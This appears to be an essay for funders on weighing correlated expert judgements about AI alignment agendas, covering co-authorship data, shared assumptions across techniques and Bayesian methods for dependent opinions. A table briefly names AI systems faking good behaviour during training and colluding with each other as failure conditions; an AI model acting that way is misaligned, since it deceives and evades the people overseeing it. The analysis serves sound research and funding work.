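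This account gives a funder good reasons to ask which forums and reading the experts share. It cannot show how often the community's members make the same mistakes, because the same forums can spread a sound argument as easily as a bad one. When someone shared the paper on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers write, the few people who replied discussed how hard the abstract was to read and did not test the paper's argument.

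Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside universities, and may have lost some of academia's strengths along with its drawbacks.

*Who writes with whom*

Co-authorship is easier to measure than culture. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) mapped co-authorship in 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They compared AI safety with AI ethics, which concentrates on present harms such as unfair decisions. They report that 83% of collaborations among authors with at least two of these papers stayed within one field.

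Roytburg and Miller also found that chains of up to five co-authorships connected 16.9% of pairs of safety and ethics researchers, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the field labels at random. The gap is real but modest. About half the authors in the network had published work that touched on both subjects.

Roytburg and Miller's evidence that the two fields depend on a few people to connect them is also weaker than it first appears. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between the fields, but the figure was still 53% when the labels were shuffled. Most of the concentration therefore comes from the network having a few very well-connected authors, and would appear however the network was divided.

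The study suggests that a funder's panel of safety researchers will probably have written little with ethics researchers. It does not show how closely alignment researchers are connected to one another, or whether co-authors make the same mistakes. It also leaves out preprints and company reports, which contain a good deal of alignment work.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) analyses 3,555 papers and finds that safety and ethics researchers both worry about transparency, reproducibility and inadequate governance. Because the two groups seldom write together, their agreement on these problems is probably better evidence than the same amount of agreement within one group. However, it is little help in judging whether any particular alignment technique would solve them.

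### The same idea without contact

Wentworth's post was a reply to people who wanted to fund almost everyone who applied to do alignment research. They argued that, as in venture capital, a funder should make many unrelated bets if no one can tell which projects will succeed. Wentworth objected that the bets would be related, because most newcomers propose the same few ideas.

Wentworth guesses that about 75% of newcomers from machine learning first suggest some way to train an AI to help align AI. People who know less about the standard arguments tend to suggest training on human feedback, or fixing problems as they appear. Those with a background in theory or older kinds of AI often reinvent inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system works out people's goals from their behaviour. Wentworth also started with a version of that idea.

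If this is right, two newcomers can make the same proposal without hearing it from each other. They may have taken similar courses and learned to solve problems with similar tools, so a funder can infer more about their backgrounds than about the proposal from their agreement. The checklist should also cover what reviewers studied before they started working on alignment.

The post is weaker evidence that the ideas are bad. Wentworth labelled it "highly subjective and tentative". In reply, evhub commented that training AI to help with alignment was a reasonable direction, though each version was a whole research topic and not yet a solution. If the newcomers are right, they may have converged because of competence rather than shared bias.

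Experienced researchers can have the same problem. Radford Neal, another commenter, pointed out that the usual reason for rejecting an idea might be wrong, and that newcomers who hear that reason from a mentor may be less likely to find the flaw. If ten experts dismiss a proposal because of one well-known objection, they are all relying on the same evidence.

Funding can strengthen that agreement. The commenter Davidmanheim wrote that promising newcomers could already get money to learn for a few months, but that anyone interested only in one of the ideas on Wentworth's list would need "a really great argument" to get funding for it. If grantmakers select researchers this way, those who remain will tend to agree that the ideas are weak, partly because the grantmakers' own view determined who got funded.

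*Lists written separately*

A reader claimed that many people could have written Yudkowsky's list about the dangers of AI. To test that claim, he published *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag* in 2022. It invited others to write a list about *corrigibility*, the property of an AI system that lets people correct it or shut it down, before seeing the one he was about to publish.

Several of the lists had points in common. Their writers wanted a system to limit its effects on the world, to avoid pursuing a task harder than necessary, and to consult people when its instructions were unclear. One writer said they had finished writing before reading any other comments, and that most of their points were "obviously" unoriginal.

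Some of this overlap comes from the invitation. Yudkowsky's post gave as examples "low impact" and "quantilization", a way of keeping a system from searching for the most extreme solution. Agreement on consulting people is a little more informative because the post did not suggest it. But the writers had probably read many of the same earlier discussions, and later ones could read the lists already in the thread.

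One contributor expected everyone else to describe how the AI should behave, so they deliberately wrote about safeguards around it: special hardware, restricted network access, constant logging and automatic power cuts. Someone replied that such differences were valuable because they made it less likely that all the lists would miss the same thing. For a funder, the list of safeguards may be worth more than another good list of the usual principles.

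### Assumptions that several techniques need

Reviewers who recommend different techniques may still rely on the same assumption. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, looked for such overlaps by comparing seven alignment techniques with seven conditions that could make them fail. They were interested in *defence in depth*, the practice of using several protections so that one can work when another fails.

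In their example, ten techniques each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If the techniques always fail together, the chance remains 10%, and nine of them add no protection.

Five of their seven techniques are enough to show the pattern. One is debate, and the others are:

- *Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)* trains a system to produce answers that people rate highly.
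- *Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF)* uses ratings from another AI system, which follows written rules.
- *Weak-to-strong generalisation* has a weaker supervisor train a more capable system, in the hope that the system will do better than its supervisor.
- *Representation engineering* finds and changes the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty.

| Assumption | Techniques that could fail if it is false |
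|---|---|
| AI abilities will not become extreme or jump suddenly | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Systems will not learn early in training to fake good behaviour | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
| AI systems will not collude | RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Later training on a narrow task will not cause widespread bad behaviour | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate |
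| Checking work is much easier than doing it | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Good behaviour learned in training will carry over safely to new situations | All five |

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation share five of the six weaknesses. If three reviewers each favour a different one of these techniques, they might seem to offer three separate reasons for optimism about alignment. But if all three reviewers assume that checking work is much easier than doing it, they could all be wrong for the same reason.

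Debate and representation engineering overlap much less. In Dung and Mai's analysis, they share only the last assumption in the table. Their supporters are therefore less likely to be relying on the same claim, although a funder should still ask them whether they are.

The seventh condition is that developers may be unwilling to spend money or give up performance for safety. This is a central problem for Scientist AI, which Dung and Mai expect to be less capable than ordinary systems for the foreseeable future. A reviewer could be right that Scientist AI is safe but wrong that companies would use it, so the funder should ask about the two claims separately.

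Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it relies on their judgement of how each technique works. Their summary table is also inconsistent with the text in places about Scientist AI and about iterated amplification, in which a person breaks hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems to learn. Their list is more useful as a set of interview questions than as a measure of how often techniques would fail together. A funder could show it to each reviewer and ask, "If this assumption were false, would you still recommend the agenda?"

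## Decide which kinds of dependence call for a discount

A link between two reviewers makes the second one's opinion worth less only when the second would have recommended the agenda even if the first had been wrong. A reviewer who copies a colleague's verdict adds nothing, but one who checks the colleague's reasoning for mistakes can add as much as a stranger would. Philosophers have argued for more than twenty years about how to distinguish copying from useful agreement. A funder can often tell the two apart by estimating two probabilities.

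### Followers who copy

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. The followers are therefore exactly as reliable as the guru, but Goldman argues that someone who already knows the guru's opinion should give the followers' opinions no weight.

To see why, suppose that a leading reviewer recommends an agenda and a follower then does the same. Call the agenda "good" if it would pass its test and "bad" if it would not. The likelihood ratio of the two recommendations together is the product of two ratios:

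- *The leader's ratio* is the chance that the leader recommends a good agenda, divided by the chance that the leader recommends a bad one.
- *The follower's ratio* is the chance that the follower agrees when the leader has recommended a good agenda, divided by the chance that the follower agrees when the leader has recommended a bad one.

A leader as reliable as the reviewers in the twelve-reviewer case has a ratio of 0.65/0.35, or 1.86. A blind follower always agrees with the leader, so the follower's ratio is 1/1. The product is still 1.86, which raises the agenda's probability from 30% to 44%. The leader's verdict alone would raise it by the same amount, as would the leader's verdict plus a hundred more blind followers.

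This holds even if the follower doesn't agree every time. Someone who goes along with the leader 80% of the time, whether the leader is right or wrong, has a ratio of 0.8/0.8, which is also 1. Barnett, in *Belief Dependence* (2019), gives the example of a student who copies a neighbour's exam answer unless a die lands on six, in which case the student writes the opposite. If the neighbour is right 65% of the time, the student will be right 60% of the time. A reviewer who follows another can therefore have a respectable record and still give a funder no additional information.

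In Goldman's account, a second expert's agreement counts only if that expert is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. The second expert can meet this condition by reaching the conclusion separately, for example by running a different experiment, or by starting from the first expert's reasons but considering objections that the first expert missed.

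In a field as small as AI safety, it seems safer for a funder who hasn't yet investigated how experts formed their opinions not to assume that those opinions are independent. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that, without evidence to the contrary, we should treat one expert's opinion as irrelevant to whether another holds it. Goldman disagreed because people who work on the same subject are so often influenced by the same third person.

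### Followers who check

Coady (*When experts disagree*, 2006) objects that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that the formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. The multiplication is ordinary probability, so the dispute is over whether real followers are like the guru's. A real follower may have chosen the leader carefully or checked the leader's work.

Jennifer Lackey developed this reply in 2013. Barnett reports that Lackey distinguishes people who parrot a source from those who assess its reliability, watch for contrary evidence and compare its claims with what they already believe. Lackey concludes that no satisfactory definition of dependence implies that a dependent opinion never counts.

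Barnett's version of a careful follower has a 50% chance of finding and correcting a mistake. If this follower never rejects a correct recommendation, they will agree with every correct recommendation and half of the wrong ones, giving a ratio of 1/0.5, or 2. The table compares this follower with several other second reviewers, each of whom agrees after the leader has recommended the agenda.

| Second reviewer | Agrees if the agenda is good | Agrees if it is bad | Ratio added | Agenda's probability |
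|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the leader | 100% | 100% | 1 | 44% |
| Catches one error in ten | 100% | 90% | 1.11 | 47% |
| Catches half the errors but rejects a fifth of sound recommendations | 80% | 50% | 1.6 | 56% |
| Judges separately | 65% | 35% | 1.86 | 60% |
| Catches half the errors and rejects nothing sound | 100% | 50% | 2 | 61% |

The best checker in the table adds slightly more than a separate reviewer, even though it started from the leader's work. This is partly because the checker is a better judge, whose final verdict is right about 83% of the time. So a funder may prefer a good reviewer who has read a colleague's report to an average one who has not.

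A tough checker adds as little as a copier if they reject sound and flawed recommendations equally often. For example, one who rejects half of each has a ratio of 0.5/0.5. A funder could test whether a reviewer can tell the two apart by giving them several old recommendations, some with known mistakes, and counting how many of each kind they accept.

### Followers who choose a leader carefully

A reviewer might know that the leader has a good record but not check the leader's argument. Suppose half of all leading reviewers are good judges who are right 80% of the time, while the other half are guessing. A funder who can't tell them apart should give any one of them a 65% chance of being right.

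Based on the leaders' past forecasts, the follower endorses 90% of the good judges and 30% of the guessers, and says nothing about the rest. When this follower joins a leader in recommending an agenda, the likelihood ratio rises from 1.86 to 2.64, and the agenda's probability from 44% to 53%, because the follower's agreement is evidence that the leader is a good judge.

But if the funder reads the same forecasts and learns that the leader is a good judge, the leader's recommendation alone has a ratio of 0.8/0.2, or 4, and the follower adds nothing. More careful followers would not help, because they can only raise the funder's confidence in the leader, and even complete confidence gives a ratio of 4.

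Barnett makes a similar point about a student who copies from a classmate after deciding that she is reliable. The useful information is the student's opinion of the classmate, which we could learn even if the student missed the exam. When a reviewer says "I trust her judgement on this", a funder should ask why and look at the evidence behind the answer.

### Agreement you could have predicted

Opinions can also be redundant even when nobody has deferred to anyone else. In another of Barnett's examples, millions of people judge a chicken's sex from the way it struts, while one person, Dawn, judges it from its head movements. Each method is right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies either one. If the millions say the chicken is male and Dawn says it is female, the two sides are equally credible. The millions may never have met, but they were certain to give the same answer because they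 used the same method, so their answers count as one opinion.

This case is a problem for the view that blind copying is the only kind of agreement that adds nothing. Lackey says a blind copier's agreement carries no weight because copying blindly is irrational, so the copier was never the leader's equal. But the people who watch the chicken strut are all perfectly rational, and how many of them agree still doesn't matter.

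A second opinion fails Barnett's test if you could have been sure of it from the first. Ten reviewers who score an agenda with the same checklist would fail if the checklist left no room for judgement. A reviewer who reads three colleagues' verdicts and sides with the majority would also fail. If the three judge independently and are each right 65% of the time, this reviewer will be right 72% of the time, but a funder who has the three verdicts can already work out the fourth.

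The test applies to individual opinions, not to people. A reviewer might copy a colleague when the colleague sounds very sure but work the problem out independently when the colleague hesitates, so the funder needs to ask how the reviewer reached this particular verdict.

When one reviewer has persuaded another, Barnett suggests asking how likely the second was to accept a good argument from the first, and how likely to accept a bad one. If the first reviewer is so charismatic that both answers are "almost certain", the second reviewer's opinion adds very little to the first.

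Barnett also notes that the philosophers Adam Elga and Thomas Kelly, who disagree about how to respond to people who reject our views, both think that dependent opinions should not count separately. Kelly writes that "numbers mean little in the absence of independence". A conclusion has strong support when many people reach it separately, but the members of a large camp may all be relying on the same argument.

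The smaller side can therefore have the stronger case. If forty reviewers recommend an agenda and four reject it, but the forty are copying one leader and the four judged separately, the vote amounts to one against four. The agenda's probability would fall from 30% to about 6%. Goldman makes the same point with creationists, who would not become more credible than evolutionary scientists by outnumbering them.

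### When everyone has read the same evidence

Reviewers who neither copy nor use a fixed method may still depend on the same few experiments. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, prove that shared evidence caps a large jury's accuracy, as in the version of Condorcet's theorem described earlier.

To see how quickly a panel reaches the ceiling, suppose again that published results point the right way 80% of the time. Suppose also that each reviewer reads them correctly 75% of the time, and that their misreadings are unrelated. A reviewer can be right by reading good evidence correctly or by misreading bad evidence, so each reviewer's chance of being right is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25, or 65%, the same as for each reviewer in the twelve-reviewer case.

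| Number of reviewers | Correct majority if they are independent | Correct majority if they share this evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 65% |
| 3 | 72% | 71% |
| 11 | 85% | 78% |
| 101 | 99.9% | 80% |

With three reviewers, the shared evidence hardly matters, because most mistakes are misreadings by one reviewer, whom the other two can outvote. With 101 reviewers, the majority has almost certainly read the evidence correctly, and the remaining errors come from the evidence itself.

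The likelihood ratio of the panel's vote has a similar ceiling. It can't exceed 0.8/0.2, or 4, however many reviewers agree. If all twelve reviewers relied on this evidence, their 9–3 vote would have a ratio just under 4 and would raise the funder's probability for the agenda from 30% to 63%. The same vote from independent reviewers would raise it to 95%.

Dietrich and List point out that, under a strict enough standard of proof, even an arbitrarily large jury might never establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt. A funder who wanted to be 90% sure before paying for an agenda would face the same problem. A second, equally good experiment with unrelated flaws would help more than another hundred readers of the first, since it would raise the ceiling from 4 to 16. With enough readers of both, the agenda's probability could reach 87%.

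### When agreement justifies more confidence than any expert has

So far, dependence has mostly been a reason to trust agreement less, but a funder who averages the experts' probabilities can trust it too little. *Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues, 2016) discusses a doctor who is 97% confident in a dosage and asks a colleague to work it out separately. The colleague is 96% confident in the same dosage. Averaging would lower the doctor's confidence to 96.5%, although the colleague has just confirmed the answer.

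Easwaran and colleagues propose a rule called Upco, which multiplies the experts' odds. If two doctors do separate calculations and put the odds that the same answer is right at about 32 to 1 and 24 to 1, their combined confidence is more than 99.8%, which is higher than either doctor's own. Easwaran and colleagues call this increase *synergy*. It makes sense because two separate calculations are unlikely to contain the same mistake.

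In its simplest form, the rule treats a report of 50% as neutral, anything higher as evidence for the agenda, and anything lower as evidence against it. That doesn't suit alignment agendas if most of them fail. Suppose two reviewers both know that 30% of comparable agendas pass, investigate this one separately, and each arrive at 44%. Each has found enough evidence to raise the probability from 30% to 44%, and together their findings raise it to about 60%. The simple rule would instead combine their reports into 38%, because both are below 50%.

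Easwaran and colleagues adjust the rule for such cases by making the shared starting point neutral. In their example, friends in Southern California all say there is an 80% chance of sun on Saturday. If the friends are only repeating how often it is sunny there, their agreement adds no evidence. A funder should therefore ask each reviewer for both the probability they started with and the one they ended with.

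If experts talk before they report their views, the same evidence can be counted twice. In another of their examples, two people who are each 60% confident share their views and both move to 69%. A third person, who is 80% confident, should move to 90% after hearing from them, but would reach 95% by treating the two 69% reports as separate evidence. Giving each report half weight corrects the error, because both reports contain the same information.

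Synergy is weaker when the experts have interpreted the same data. Easwaran and colleagues imagine two weather forecasters who are each 55% confident of rain. Each thinks the data support either a 60% or a 40% chance, and is 75% sure that the figure is 60%. Their agreement should make them 90% sure of the 60% figure, which raises their confidence in rain only to 58%. That confidence could not pass 60% however many forecasters agreed.

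Shared evidence doesn't impose this kind of limit if that evidence settles the question. People who split a restaurant bill all look at the same total, but their arithmetic errors can be unrelated, so agreement between them is strong evidence. Similarly, several mathematicians who check the formal argument behind Scientist AI could together become very confident that the proof is valid. But they may all depend on the same weak evidence about whether the proof's assumptions would hold for a real system.

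*Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) shows that laypeople can sometimes use the Upco rule to resolve disagreements between experts. When the opinions are about objective chances, using the rule effectively adds the other person's evidence to your own.

### Varied sources are usually better, but not always

Barnett gives a reason to look for reviewers with different skills. Suppose one reviewer is right 97% of the time about theory and 70% about experiments, while the other has the opposite strengths. If questions are split evenly between the two subjects, each reviewer is right about 83% of the time. When they agree, there is a 99% chance that they are right, compared with 96% for two equally accurate reviewers whose errors are unrelated. The two specialists rarely make the same mistake because, on any question, one of them knows the subject well.

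The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed that using a variety of sources can be a disadvantage when the sources may not be reliable at all. Suppose a funder has two new tests of whether an AI system is honest. Each has a 20% chance of being sound, in which case it always gives the right answer. An unsound test passes 20% of systems at random, honest or not. The funder can run one test twice or each test once.

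Two passes from the same test have a likelihood ratio of 7.25, while one pass from each of the two tests gives about 5.1. An unsound test would pass a system twice only 4% of the time, so the second pass is a good sign that the test works. If the funder uses both tests, each has passed the system only once, so there is less reason to trust either.

In this model, repeating one test is better than using both only if an honest system has less than a 50% chance of passing any one run. Here the chance is 36%. If unsound tests passed half of all systems, the chance would be 60%, and using both tests would be better, with a ratio of 2.25 compared with 2 for repeating one.

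The result also requires an unsound test to give a fresh random answer each time. If the test repeats its first mistake, a second run adds no evidence. The argument is therefore a poor defence of a panel whose members share a bias, because they would repeat one another's mistakes. The twelve reviewers also recommend 65% of good agendas, which is above the 50% limit. A funder choosing a panel like that should still prefer variety.

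### Disagreement about other questions

Finnur Dellsén argues that experts' consensus on one question can be stronger evidence if they disagree about other questions. If people who agree about an agenda often disagree on related subjects, they are probably not all following the same leader.

In the twelve-reviewer case, the first group of four voted 4–0. If the funder thinks it equally likely that the four judged separately and that three copied the fourth, the vote has a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. If the funder then learns that these four regularly split on other agendas, it can rule out blind copying. The ratio rises to 11.9, and the agenda's probability after this group's vote is 84% instead of 49%.

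That calculation assumes the reviewers would have copied on the other agendas too. A group could argue freely about details while requiring its members to accept one central claim. Debate researchers who disagree about how to train the debaters might all have joined the field because they thought debate would work. The most useful disagreements are about questions on which the suspected leader has a well-known opinion.

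Too much disagreement is also a bad sign, because reviewers who contradict one another on everything may be guessing. If they are, their occasional agreement is worth little. The funder needs evidence that they are competent, such as their record on questions with known answers.

### When the experts share a bias

A shared bias can be worse than copying, because even the first opinion may be worth little, whereas copying leaves the leader's opinion intact. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies sponsoring research on more promising drugs could explain part of the gap, but the gap is large enough to make a favourable result from a company less informative.

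Suppose supporters of an agenda would recommend 95% of good agendas like it and 80% of bad ones. A recommendation from one supporter would then have a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, and four together would have a ratio of only about 2, even if the supporters' remaining errors were unrelated. A rejection from a supporter would have a ratio of 0.25, making it much stronger evidence against the agenda than an ordinary reviewer's rejection, which has a ratio of 0.54.

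Goldman warns that bias is harder for outsiders to see when it affects a whole field, since the other experts they might consult have it too. To judge an alignment agenda, the funder could consult people who would gain nothing from its success and whose own work doesn't rely on its central assumption.

### A rule for the four cases

| Case | How to recognise it | How to count the agreement |
|---|---|---|
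| Copying | The second reviewer would have agreed whether the first was right or wrong | Count only the first opinion |
| Checked deference | The second looked for mistakes, and has rejected the first's conclusions before | Count the first opinion, then multiply by the follower's ratio |
| Shared evidence | Both read the same results and interpreted them separately | Let agreement raise confidence in the interpretation, up to the limit set by the evidence |
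| Shared bias | The same interest or mistaken assumption would lead both to recommend bad agendas | Discount even the first opinion, and look for reviewers without the bias |

One group can contain several of these cases. Suppose the funder interviews the first four reviewers and finds that one led, one copied the leader, one checked the leader's work, and one judged separately from different evidence. The leader and the separate reviewer each have a ratio of 1.86, and the copier has a ratio of 1. If the checker catches half of the leader's errors but rejects a fifth of sound recommendations, the checker's ratio is 1.6. Multiplying the four ratios gives a combined ratio of about 5.5. It would have been 11.9 if all four had judged separately, and 1.86 if the other three had copied the leader.

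## Calculate how many independent experts a panel is worth

Interviews can show how each member of a small group reached a verdict. For a whole panel, it is easier to summarise the dependence between experts with the *error correlation* (ρ), which is 0 if two experts' errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. A funder can use ρ to calculate the *effective number of experts*, which is the number of independent experts who would be as informative as the panel. With plausible correlations, the twelve reviewers are worth about 3.3 independent ones, and their 9–3 vote raises the agenda's probability from 30% to about 55%. If the reviewers were independent, the same vote would raise it to 95%.

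### Where the formula comes from

Suppose thirty reviewers each estimate how an agenda would score on a 100-point test. Each reviewer's errors average zero over many agendas and have a standard deviation of 10 points, so their variance is 100. The errors of any two reviewers have a correlation of 0.3.

We can split each reviewer's error into a part that all the reviewers share and a part that is the reviewer's own. With ρ = 0.3, the shared part has a variance of 30 and the individual part a variance of 70. Averaging thirty estimates cuts the individual variance to 70/30, or 2.3, but leaves the shared variance at 30, so the panel's average has a variance of 32.3. *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (2021) describes the shared part as a constant penalty, however large the group becomes.

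For n reviewers whose errors each have variance σ², the general result is

variance of the average = σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

The average of m independent reviewers would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives

effective number of experts = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The thirty reviewers are worth 100/32.3, or about 3.1, independent experts. Adding more reviewers can't remove the shared variance of 30, so no panel with this correlation can be worth more than 100/30, or about 3.3. In general, the limit is 1/ρ.

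| Reviewers | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 12 | 12 | 5.7 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| 30 | 30 | 7.7 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| No limit | No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

At ρ = 0.3, the first three reviewers are worth 1.9 independent ones, and the next 27 add only 1.2.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper bounds "tend to be remarkably low". They focused on jointly normal errors, which they considered easy to work with and often a reasonable approximation. The simple formula also assumes that all experts are equally accurate and every pair is equally correlated. Survey statisticians call the term 1 + (n − 1)ρ the *design effect*, which *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation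 of Small Language Models* (2026) credits to a 1965 work by Kish.

Like Broomell and Budescu's model, the formula misses a shared bias that shifts every score by the same amount.

The reviewers' shared error is also hard to detect from their scores. In the example, the variance of the scores around their own average is only 70. A funder who took that as the total error variance and assumed the reviewers were independent would expect the panel's average to be off by about 1.5 points, but the true figure is 5.7. Gaba, in *Question the Consensus of Experts*, warns businesses about this mistake and suggests that ten similar experts may provide the same information as two or three independent ones. By the formula, that corresponds to a ρ between about 0.26 and 0.44.

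### The twelve reviewers

The twelve reviewers belong to three groups of four, so a single error correlation ρ won't describe them. Suppose ρ is 0.6 between members of the same group and 0.1 between members of different groups. Real values would have to be estimated separately.

Each reviewer has a correlation of 1 with themselves, 0.6 with each of three colleagues and 0.1 with each of eight outsiders. These sum to 1 + 1.8 + 0.8 = 3.6, which replaces 1 + (n − 1)ρ in the formula. The 12-person panel is worth 12/3.6, or 3.33 independent reviewers. One reviewer from each of the three groups would be worth 2.5, so the other nine add only about 0.8.

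To apply this to the vote, the funder needs logarithms. Multiplying the likelihood ratios of independent reviewers is the same as adding their logarithms, and the correction divides that total by 3.6:

1. If the reviewers were independent, the 9–3 vote would have a likelihood ratio of 41, whose natural logarithm is 3.71.
2. Dividing 3.71 by 3.6 gives 1.03, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 2.8.
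3. The prior odds of 0.43 become 0.43 × 2.8, or 1.2, which is a probability of about 55%.

Put another way, the majority of six votes counts as a majority of 1.67 independent votes.

Kahn (2004) derives this correction for experts who report probabilities in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities*. The correction divides each expert's evidence by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, assuming that the logarithms of the experts' odds are normally distributed, with the same variances and correlations whether the claim is true or false. The same reasoning applies to the three groups because each reviewer's correlations sum to 3.6. The correction is exact for normally distributed scores and approximate for votes.

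The correction is a very good approximation for two reviewers. If two reviewers from the same group both recommend an agenda, the exact likelihood ratio is 2.16 and the correction gives 2.17. With more reviewers, the correction can be too high or too low, because the correlations between pairs no longer determine how often all the reviewers are wrong at once.

*A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates panels of 14 advisers, each right 70% of the time, whose verdicts all depend partly on one hidden factor. In the more strongly correlated version, all 14 were wrong on about one question in 66, compared with one in twenty million if they had been independent. Their unanimous verdicts were still right about 23 times as often as they were wrong. The correction would have given a ratio of about 10, so it was too cautious here.

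The correction is too generous if the dependence comes from occasional copying. Suppose twelve reviewers judge separately 70% of the time and all copy one leader the other 30%, which makes ρ equal to 0.3. If they vote 12–0, they have almost certainly copied, and the true likelihood ratio is about 1.9, while the correction gives 5.6. A funder who suspects copying should therefore ask the reviewers about it directly.

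### Which reviewer to add

Adding reviewers can make a panel's average less informative. To calculate the effective number for groups of unequal size, the funder squares the number of reviewers and divides by the sum of all the entries in their correlation matrix, including each reviewer's correlation of 1 with themselves. For the original panel, this gives 144/43.2, or 3.33 again.

If four more reviewers join the first group, the panel is worth 256/80, or 3.2, independent experts. Adding a single reviewer from a fourth group instead raises the number to 169/46.6, or 3.63, if that reviewer is as accurate as the others and has a correlation of 0.1 with each of them.

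| Panel | Effective number, equal weights | Effective number, best weights |
|---|---|---|
| Original twelve | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Four more from the first group | 3.20 | 3.40 |
| One from a fourth group | 3.63 | 3.79 |
| Four from a fourth group | 4.00 | 4.00 |

The four extra members of the first group have some new information, but a simple average now gives that group eight of the sixteen votes, so its shared error gets half the weight in the result. The best weights would reduce the group's share from 50% to about 35%. Giving each group a third would work almost as well, and the funder could do it without knowing the exact correlations.

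The newcomer from a fourth group should get more weight than anyone else, about 18% instead of the 8% of an equal vote. Weighted this way, the thirteen reviewers are worth 3.79 independent ones. The original three groups would be worth at most 3.75, even with unlimited members.

Using the best weights, a recommendation from a thirteenth reviewer in the first group would leave the agenda's probability at about 55%. A recommendation from the outsider would raise it to 63%, and a rejection from the outsider would lower it to 42%.

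*Aggregating Correlated Estimations with (Almost) no Training* (Delemazure, Durand and Mathieu, 2023) describes a more extreme panel, in which 20 of 24 members are strongly correlated and the other four are independent of everyone. If the 20 were exact copies of one another, a simple average of all 24 would be worth 1.4 independent members. Averaging the 20 first, and then averaging the result with the other four, would be worth 5.

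Real groups are less clearly defined, so Delemazure and colleagues designed a rule that infers the groups from the scores. On artificial data, it did better than the other rules when there was little data for estimating the correlations. When the correlations were well known, a standard statistical method that used them did better. With either approach, one set of matching scores can't show whether the experts are all correct or all mistaken in the same way.

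### When the evidence partly overlaps

Two reviewers may have read about the same experiment and each also have evidence of their own. *Combining Overlapping Information* (Clemen, 1987) studies how a decision maker should combine opinions that are dependent because they share some evidence.

Suppose the shared experiment has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of an agenda, and each of two reviewers has separate evidence with a ratio of 2. Each reviewer starts at 30%, applies a combined ratio of 6 and reports 72%. If the funder treats the reports as independent and multiplies the two ratios, they get 36, which implies a probability of 94% but counts the experiment twice. Counting it once gives a ratio of 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 and a probability of 84%.

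Now suppose the shared experiment was unfavourable, with a ratio of ½, and each reviewer's own evidence had a ratio of 12. Each still reports 72%, but the combined ratio is ½ × 12 × 12 = 72, which raises the probability to 97%. A funder who treated the reports as independent would count the unfavourable experiment twice and be too pessimistic.

So the same two reports could justify 72% if all the evidence were shared, or 97% if the only shared evidence was unfavourable. A funder can't choose between these answers from the reports alone. It helps to ask reviewers which findings changed their estimates, and by how much each one did.

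### When to go beyond the average

Averaging experts' probabilities can be too cautious, as it was for the two doctors who calculated the same dosage. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) gives another example. Someone picks at random between a fair coin and a two-headed coin, flips it, and gets heads. A forecaster who sees this should put the chance that the coin is two-headed at 2/3.

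If a second forecaster saw the same flip and also reports 2/3, the combined probability is still 2/3. If the second forecaster saw a different flip of the same coin, which also landed heads, the combined probability is 4/5. The reports are identical in both cases, so the funder has to know how much the evidence overlaps to combine them correctly.

*Extremising* means moving an average probability closer to 0% or 100%. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) summarises a justification for it that Baron and others gave in 2014. Each forecaster should allow for useful information that other people have, and so should stay closer to the starting point than the group's combined information would warrant. Averaging the forecasts keeps this caution, even though the group as a whole has the information that each member is missing.

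The neutral point should be the experts' shared starting point, not 50%, as with Easwaran and colleagues' rule. Neyman and Roughgarden multiply the distance from that point to the panel's average by a recommended factor, which approaches 1.73 for large panels. If reviewers on a large panel start at 30% and average 44%, the adjusted figure is 30 + 1.73 × 14, or about 54%.

In Kahn's model, the average evidence per expert, measured in log odds, should be multiplied by the effective number of experts. The twelve reviewers' votes contain an average of 0.31 units of evidence each (3.71 divided by 12), which would raise the agenda's probability from 30% to only 37%. Multiplying that average by the effective number, 3.33, gives 1.03 units, the same figure as before, and raises the probability to 55%. If the reviewers were identical, the effective number would be 1 and the average would need no adjustment.

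In Kahn's example, two experts assign probabilities of 70% and 80% to an event with a prior probability of 50%. If their probabilities are well calibrated, the formula gives 76% when ρ is 0.95, close to the 75% average, and 90% when ρ is 0.

*Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) draws the same conclusion for teams. The average forecast of people who work closely together needs little extremising, while the average of forecasts from widely different sources needs much more. Reviewers from one alignment group are likely to need little extremising, but a panel with a theorist, an experimentalist and someone from outside the field may need more.

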